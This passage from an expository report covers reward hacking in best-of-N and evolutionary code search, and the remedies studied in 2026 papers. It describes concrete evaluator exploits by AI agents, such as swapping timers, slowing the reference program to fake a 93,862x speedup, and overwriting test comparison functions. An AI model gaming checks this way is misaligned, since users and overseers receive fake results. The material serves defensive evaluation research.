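3. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winners, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u).
4. For the best of N, the average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula.

The divergence would be exactly log N if the winner always came from the top 1/N of answers, but the winner's rank varies, which is why a term is subtracted. The divergence is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Multiplying the number of candidates by ten adds at most 2.3, so even a very large best-of-N search stays fairly close to what the model would ordinarily write.

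With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this form after looking at data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also fitted an experiment with N up to 60,000. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values. The peak comes at about 148 candidates. At 10,000 the answers keep 81% of the peak gain, and it takes about 24 million candidates to lose all of it.

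That decline is much gentler than the one in the kernel example, where the real speedup fell by 61% between 22 and 1,000 candidates. A learned score tends to become less reliable gradually as the answers get more unusual, whereas the kernel exploit's chance of winning goes from small to large as N passes 1,000. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline in Gao's experiments even slower.

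Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They didn't expect their GPT-3-era models to manipulate the score deliberately, and they warn that the pattern may not hold for models that can. The agents that replaced the timing functions in Nvidia's benchmark can, so it would be unwise to use the curve to predict how quickly a modern kernel search goes wrong.

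### How far can the loss go?

More recent theory gives limits that don't depend on one experiment. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the gap between the answer that best-of-N picks and a good answer from some comparison strategy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with scores between 0 and 1, the gap is at most about

C/N + √N × ε

Here C is larger when the model rarely produces the good answers, and ε is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score on the model's ordinary output. As N grows, the first term falls because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer, while the second rises because the search is more likely to find answers that the evaluator misjudges.

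The square root arises because a score can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong on a few answers. If all the error is concentrated on a fraction 1/N of the answers, the mean squared error on those answers is N times the overall mean squared error, so their root-mean-square error is √N times the overall value. Best-of-N samples N answers, so on average it includes one of them.

The best choice of N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3). For the best N to be 100 times larger, ε would have to shrink by a factor of 1,000. Collecting more candidates is usually much easier than improving an evaluator that much.

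Huang and colleagues also prove that the second term can't be improved in general, by constructing problems on which the loss grows at that rate. On many real problems the loss is smaller. For example, suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a fake that scores 1 but is worth 0, and the score is otherwise exact. Then √N × ε is 0.1 for 10 candidates and 1 for 1,000, while the chance of a fake winner is 0.01 for 10 candidates and 0.63 for 1,000.

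Khalaf and colleagues prove that as N increases, the average true quality of the best-of-N winner changes direction at most once. It can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because the theorem allows quality to keep rising however large N gets, it doesn't support their description of the rise and fall as inevitable. The theorem also doesn't give the location of the turning point, and finding it requires some measurements of true quality.

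A small region of inaccurate scores can be enough to lower the true quality of the selected answer. In one experiment, the score matched the true quality of 60,000 model-written answers except at the top of the ranking, where higher scores meant worse answers. Even when only the top 5% were affected, a more cautious selection rule beat best-of-N by about 10% with roughly 50 or more candidates. With 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that the highest-scoring answer comes from the top 5%.

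Neither paper studied timing scripts or proof checkers, and both assume independent draws. Their results show how selection can go wrong even if the mix of candidates the model produces never changes.

### Feedback changes the mix

In evolutionary search, the share of candidates that are exploits grows once the search finds one. Suppose a search runs for ten rounds of 100 candidates, and a fresh candidate has a 0.1% chance of being an exploit. After finding an exploit, the search produces half of each later round by editing that exploit, and 80% of the edits preserve it. The chance that a candidate is an exploit then rises from 0.1% to about 40%.

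If the first exploit appears in round three, about 280 of the 700 candidates in the remaining rounds will share it. Independent draws would add fewer than one exploit on average over the same rounds. Averaged over all runs, including those that never find an exploit, the search with feedback produces about 135 exploits, compared with one for the independent search.

The chance of finding at least one exploit is 63% in both cases, because the two searches don't differ until the first exploit appears. After that, feedback makes it harder to recover. In an independent search, someone who inspects and rejects the fake winner can still choose from hundreds of legitimate kernels. In an evolutionary search, the runners-up may be copies of the exploit, like the 69 programs in the worst IBM run, and the search will have spent less of its budget on legitimate programs.

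Feedback can also make the first exploit easier to find if the exploit can develop in stages. Suppose it needs two unusual changes, each of which appears in one candidate in 1,000. Without feedback, about one candidate in a million has both. But if the first change alone raises the score, the search keeps it and then needs about 1,000 more candidates to find the second. The total is about 2,000 candidates instead of a million.

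A kernel could evolve gradually to skip more and more of its work, but DeepSeek's Lean trick could not have evolved that way because neither of its two parts worked alone.

Training the model changes it more fundamentally than editing earlier candidates does. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning and found that, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, reinforcement learning's KL divergence from that model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model that the previous one produced. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadrupled the divergence, whereas doubling N in best-of-N adds at most 0.7. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the true score and to damage it, and it reached a higher peak, so a larger divergence didn't mean worse answers.

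Feedback can also raise p, since editing a nearly correct program is often easier than starting again. Whether it helps or hurts depends on which kind of candidate scores highest early in the search. This may partly explain why the gap between visible and held-out scores in SpecBench widened under some search strategies and stayed fairly flat under another.

### When a larger search does no harm

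If q is zero, no amount of search can produce a false result. Stroebl and colleagues give proof checkers as the standard example. The search can still succeed if such an evaluator rejects some correct candidates, because it can keep trying. But q must be zero across every step between the candidate and the recorded result, and DeepSeek's scripts let false proofs through even though Lean's kernel had accepted none of them. This requirement also doesn't cover the formalization, which can be wrong even if every check works.

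The winner is unlikely to be an exploit as long as N is well below 1/q. If the search stops at the first candidate that passes, q also has to be small compared with p, as GenProg's mostly wrong patches showed.

Selection by score is also less dangerous if honest candidates can score as high as exploits, as on pass/fail tests. Suppose one candidate in 100 honestly reaches the maximum score, one in 1,000 reaches it by an exploit, and the search breaks ties at random. As the search grows, the chance that the winner is an exploit levels off at 1 in 11, or 9%, instead of approaching 100%.

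If the best honest candidates outscore the exploits, a larger search can pick an honest winner where a smaller one would pick an exploit. Suppose that most kernels run at 1.2 times PyTorch's speed, one in 10 fakes a speedup of 1.5, and one in 1,000 honestly reaches 2. The top-scoring kernel is fake 10% of the time with one candidate, 65% with 10, and 90% with 100, but only 37% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000. This is the falling-then-rising pattern in Khalaf's theorem. Someone who tested this search only up to 100 candidates would conclude that more search made the results worse.

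Once an exploit has the highest score, the user will receive a fake solution however many more candidates the search draws. Further draws waste computing time and may replace the exploit with a higher-scoring one. The risk of a fake winner therefore levels off in a very large search, although the reported score may continue to rise.

### Stronger models

A stronger model solves more tasks, which raises p, but it may also find subtler gaps in the evaluator, which raises q. Which effect matters more depends on how the search selects its final answer.

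In the earlier example of 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, with no limit on the number of draws, a better model might raise p on the hard tasks from 0.0001 to 0.01. If q stays at 0.001, the overall false share falls from 18% to 2%. If the better model is also ten times as likely to produce an exploit, so that q becomes 0.01 on every task, the false share still falls, to 12%, because p on the hard tasks rises a hundredfold and q only tenfold.

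Best-of-N gives the opposite result if exploits outscore honest work, because one exploit among the N candidates is then enough to win. For a fixed N, the chance of this depends only on q, the probability that any one candidate is an exploit. With 100 candidates, it stays at 9.5% if the better model produces exploits as rarely as the old one (q = 0.1%), and rises to 63% if it produces them ten times as often.

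The measurements are also mixed. In the HumanEval experiments, a smaller share of stronger models' passing programs were wrong, but each of their wrong programs was more likely to pass. Iyengar found the second pattern on MBPP and CodeContests as well. For evaluators that accept everything scoring above a cut-off, he attributes this pattern to how the cut-off was calibrated. A cut-off that rejects a weak model's mistakes may be too low to reject a strong model's mistakes, which look better.

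Gao and colleagues compared two model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the search. Both models' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the learned score and the true score was also almost the same. Greater size therefore didn't make over-optimization worse, but two models from 2022 are limited evidence about agents that can read and edit a harness.

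Strength is not the only factor in how often current models cheat. Their cheating rates on CheatBench vary widely, probably more because of differences in training than in ability. Models are also hard to compare fairly, because people give stronger models harder tasks. A model that can solve all 100 tasks in the example will soon be given another 100, including some it can solve only once in 10,000 attempts. On those, the false share depends on whether the evaluator has improved too.

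## What reduces loopholes and at what cost

Many of the exploits in earlier sections were found only after developers had published their results. Finding an evaluator's flaws before a search begins usually takes less effort, and in 2026 researchers began to automate this by having language models attack an evaluator and repair it. Other remedies check candidates a second time or change how the search selects its final solution. Most of these remedies also reject some legitimate solutions.

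### Attacking the evaluator before the search does

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use language models in three roles. Each round goes like this:

1. A *hacker* tries to get full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts, and the later ones can draw on a summary of why the earlier ones failed.
2. A *fixer* studies the successful attack and edits the evaluator to block it.
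3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If the edited evaluator rejects its solution, the system discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

The loop ends when all three attacks in a round fail, or after ten rounds. The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which makes it a more effective attacker than a model that sees only the task. On one KernelBench task, it raised the reported speedup by slowing PyTorch down instead of speeding the kernel up. It found the reference program in memory and made it do useless matrix multiplications, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts.

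To test the repaired KernelBench harness, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 known exploits from public reports, including the memory exploit and hidden streams, and told Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry them out. Its success rate fell from 62% to zero. When the model had to invent its own attacks, the rate fell from 76% to zero, although the loop had used only the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. Both rates count only attacks with a reported speedup of at least 12 times, so a false threefold speedup could still get through.

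The loop worked less well on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where agents work on a command line and each task has its own tests. After the repairs, the success rate fell from 50% to 39% for known exploits and from 39% to 17% for newly invented ones. Some tasks can't be repaired this way. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the test container a securely erased file looks the same as one that was only deleted.

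The experiments cost about $5,000 in total in model calls, and the main KernelBench runs took about 48 hours on eight H200 GPUs. The loss of honest solutions may matter more. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one logistic regression debugging task, for example, the fixer added a test that compared gradients with a reference. The test stopped hackers from faking convergence, but it also rejected solutions that added regularization, a common refinement.

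The problem was worse on KernelBench, where the final evaluator rejected every honest kernel along with every attack. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution instead of a solver model. The reference never calls the PyTorch function that kernel writers normally use to load their CUDA code, so the fixer could block that function and the reference would still pass. The researchers then had a model relax two of the restrictions. With those changes, the evaluator accepted 98% of Gemini's honest kernels and 92% of Claude Opus 4.7's, and still no attack succeeded.

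### Isolating the evaluator

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, first moves the evaluator to a separate sandbox that the agent can't access and copies in only the files that the task is supposed to produce. The hacker and fixer then take turns as before. The system accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, a collection of known honest solutions still passes, and a new solver succeeds.

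The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 solved 102 Terminal Bench tasks honestly, and how often it succeeded when told to cheat.

| State of the evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks, code hidden | Attacks using known exploits | Attacks, code readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
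| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Final version, repairs not validated | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Isolation offers the best trade-off here, because it more than halves the success rate of attacks on hidden code without losing any honest solutions. It does almost nothing against an attacker who can read the code. KernelBench shows the same pattern. With the code hidden, isolation alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate from 85.5% to zero, but when Sol could read the evaluator, it still succeeded in 62.9% of attempts on the final version. KernelBench's code is public, so the 62.9% figure is more relevant to many searches.

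Repeated rounds help because a repair can also have gaps. In a task to fix a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker disabled the function that compared the program's answers with the correct ones. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, and the next attack overwrote it. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks per task and made one validated repair, attackers who could read the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

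The remaining successful attacks fall on only 18 of the 102 tasks. With three attempts per task, the 12.1% in the table amounts to about 37 successes, or about two in three attempts on those 18 tasks, so even a small search that tried to cheat on them would succeed. The other 84 tasks may not be safe either, because an attack that works one time in ten would fail three times in a row 73% of the time.

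These attacks can help compare versions of an evaluator, but like the Lean bug hunts, they don't show how often an ordinary search would return a false result. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that another attack-and-repair system, BenchJack, reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, but only on benchmarks without fatal design flaws.

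### A second agent that reads the code

Vesper, the evolutionary search system introduced in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, has a second agent review each candidate that passes evaluation. If the reviewer flags a candidate as exploiting the evaluator, Vesper doesn't use that candidate as a parent for new ones. The reviewer runs on a small model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, even when a stronger model writes the candidates.

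The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358. Without the reviewer, some of Vesper's candidates scored more than 10 billion. With the reviewer, Vesper rejected 7.8% of the candidates from gpt-5.2-codex in one configuration and 16.6% in another, but none from the small model.

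Discarding every score above 3 after the search was much simpler than using the reviewer and worked just as well. The best remaining score was 2.63599 without the reviewer, the same as the best with it. No valid solution can score above 3, because the circles' total area, π times the sum of the squared radii, can't exceed 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size, so the sum is at most √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

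The reviewer also used part of the search budget. Under the same limit of 40 million tokens, Vesper produced 338 candidates with the reviewer and 452 without it. For the small model, which apparently never cheated, the best score was lower with the reviewer (2.627 versus 2.636). Each configuration had only two runs, so the difference in scores could be due to chance.

A reviewer should be more valuable when an exploit's score is believable, because no score cutoff would remove it. The paper gives no error rate for Vesper's reviewer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reviewer would handle such exploits.

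### Recomputing the winner exactly

Some exploits depend on the tolerance an evaluator allows for rounding errors. Suppose a circle-packing evaluator lets circles overlap each other and the edge of the square by 0.001. Every radius can then grow by about 0.0005. For 26 circles, this adds 0.013 to the sum of the radii, which is seven times AlphaEvolve's margin over the best human result.

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) used it in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* to confirm a new bound on how many operations it takes to multiply large matrices. For two n × n matrices, this number grows roughly as n^ω. The smallest possible ω is unknown, but the paper lowers the best proven upper limit from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

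The proof depends on a set of nearly 7 million numbers that satisfy an inequality. AlphaEvolve improved the program that searches for these numbers. That program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result, and a bound that improves by only 0.00016 leaves little room for error. Dupont and colleagues therefore rounded the final numbers to fractions and used exact arithmetic to recompute everything that depends on them.

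The inequality also contains logarithms, which usually can't be written as fractions. The check replaces each one with a fraction that is slightly too high or too low, whichever makes the inequality harder to satisfy. For example, one side includes log₂ 7 = 2.80735…. If the other side is large enough when the check uses 2.8074, it is also large enough for the true value.

A slow check is practical here because it runs once, on the final result, while the search can keep using fast arithmetic. Dupont and colleagues don't report its running time or any exploit it caught. The check would not reveal a mistake in the inequality itself, because the search and the check use the same formula.

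### What a second check buys

A second check lowers the per-candidate rate, but a larger search can cancel the benefit. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, that any exploit outscores all honest work, and that an independent check catches 99% of exploits. One candidate in 100,000 is then an exploit that passes both the evaluator and the check. With N candidates, the chance that the winner is fake is

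1 − (1 − 0.00001)^N

which is about 5% for N = 5,000, compared with 99% without the check. At 500,000 candidates it is 99% again. A check that misses one exploit in 100 lets the search grow by a factor of 100 before the original risk returns.

A second check that also catches 99% of exploits helps a great deal if its misses are unrelated to the first check's. The last column below shows the result if half of the exploits that pass the first check also pass the second.

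| Candidates | No check | One check | Two checks, unrelated misses | Two checks, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 5% | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 39% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 92% |

If the second check misses half of the exploits that the first one misses, adding it only halves the rate at which exploits get through. Such overlap is common. The Collatz "disproof" got past two proof checkers, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which combining several learned scoring models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Two checks are more likely to have different weaknesses if they use different methods, such as running held-out tests and reading the code.

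The amount of checking needed depends on whether it can wait until the search ends. If the search draws independent candidates, checking can start with the highest scorer and move down the ranking until a candidate passes. With 5,000 candidates there are about five exploits at the top, so this takes about six checks. An evolutionary search needs many more checks, because it has to check every candidate that might become a parent.

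### When held-out tests stop being held out

Held-out tests lose much of their value once their results influence which candidate is kept, even if no model ever reads the tests. Suppose a wrong program has a 2% chance of passing them. A developer who tests one wrong program will rarely be fooled, but one who tests 100 different wrong programs and keeps any that pass has an 87% chance of keeping at least one, with a perfect held-out score.

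The same thing can happen to researchers. Zhong and colleagues kept their KernelBench attacks separate from the process of revising the evaluator by generating them once and running the same set against every version. But they relaxed the two restrictions because the evaluator had rejected honest kernels, and the 98% and 92% acceptance rates come from those same kernels. Acceptance rates might be somewhat lower for new honest kernels.

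The safest approach is to reserve some tests for a single use at the end. If the result is bad and the developer resumes the search, they need new tests to judge the next result fairly, and writing those can take a lot of work for a large program.

### False alarms and mistaken judges

When exploits are rare, even an accurate check will flag more legitimate candidates than exploits. Suppose a check catches 99% of exploits and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate candidates. Among 5,000 candidates with five exploits, it will flag about five exploits and 50 legitimate candidates, so 91% of its flags are wrong.

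Wrongly rejecting a valid candidate does little harm when the search has many similar ones, because the next-best is nearly as good. The loss is greater when the candidate is a breakthrough, and reviewers may be more likely to reject a breakthrough because unusual methods and very high scores look suspicious. A person can check a flagged winner before discarding it, which takes little time if only the top few candidates need review.

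Language models do much of this judging, and their accuracy varies with the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a test in which a model was right only 55.4% of the time when it had to recognise malicious repairs to real software. Models are better at recognising blatant cheating. For an audit of command-line benchmarks, Zhong and colleagues had a model examine 4,848 attack runs that had passed, and it classified 75% of them as exploits. The researchers checked the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false alarms, but that check did not measure how many exploits the model missed among the other 25% of runs.

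A judge may also share weaknesses with the model it assesses. In the follow-up study, GPT-5.6 Sol was both one of the attackers and the judge of which attacks counted as exploits. If it misclassified some of its own exploits as honest solutions, Sol's measured success rates would be too low.

### Stopping early

Changing the selection rule can reduce the damage without repairing the evaluator. In the earlier kernel example, a user who stopped at about 22 candidates would get nearly all the benefit of the search with a 2% risk of a fake winner.

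It is difficult to know how many candidates to generate. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm estimates the best number from a sample of candidates whose measured scores and true quality are both known. They tested it on answers from small language models, using a learned scoring model as a substitute for true quality, and it found the number at which quality peaked when there was a peak.

Rare exploits are harder to plan for. If one in 1,000 kernels is an exploit, someone who carefully checks 500 has a 61% chance of finding none. The measured score will then seem perfectly reliable, so the algorithm will not stop.

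Early stopping also misses solutions that appear only after many attempts. For example, the small model Gemma-2B would fail to solve most of the CodeContests problems it solved with 10,000 samples if it had to stop after 22.

### Rejecting implausible scores

Discarding scores above a limit takes almost no effort, and it can't remove a valid result if the limit is a mathematical bound, as in circle packing. The hardware limit for GPU kernels works similarly, but it needs to be applied carefully when a task contains unnecessary work.

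Where no such bound exists, the cutoff is a guess about how good an honest solution can be. Rejecting any kernel more than 10 times faster than PyTorch would remove most of the largest fake speedups, but also the legitimate 64-fold speedup on diagonal multiplication. In research, a guess based on past results is most likely to be wrong when the search has found something new, so it makes more sense to send high scores to a person or a stricter check than to discard them automatically. Neither approach catches a kernel that alters the timer to show a believable speedup.

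### Choosing among good candidates

*Soft best-of-N* picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. The chance of picking candidate i, with score rᵢ, is

e^(λrᵢ) / (e^(λr₁) + … + e^(λr_N))

With λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N.

This rule gives no protection against an extreme fake speedup when it is applied directly to speedups. With 999 genuine kernels whose speedups are between 1 and 2, and one exploit with a reported speedup of 150, the rule picks the exploit more than 99.9% of the time even at λ = 0.1. At that setting, a kernel with a speedup of 2 is only about 10% more likely to be picked than one with a speedup of 1. HedgeTune avoids this problem by converting scores to percentile ranks, so an exploit can be only slightly ahead of the best genuine kernel.

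A simpler rule based on ranks is to pick at random from the top 5%. With 1,000 kernels, there are 50 candidates, one of which, on average, is an exploit. The chance of picking an exploit is 2%, compared with 63% for best-of-N, and the average real speedup is 1.94 instead of 0.74. If the candidates are independent, the risk stays at about 2% however large the search becomes.

Evidence from real systems is less encouraging. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-N on models that control robots, with 75 candidates for each choice. In 60 test cases, each repeated ten times, no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations of safety constraints under every type of scoring error. The paper calls the improvement modest.

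The rule also fails once exploits fill the top of the ranking. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, more than a third of all candidates scored about as high as the exploit, so choosing at random from the top 5% would almost certainly have selected an exploit.

Picking at random from the top 5% would usually miss a rare discovery. If one genuine kernel in 1,000 ran 10 times faster than PyTorch, this method would select it only about 2% of the time, the same as for an equally rare fake. That may be acceptable when many candidates are nearly as good as the best, but it would defeat the purpose of a search like the one for ω, where only the best result improves on what mathematicians already know.
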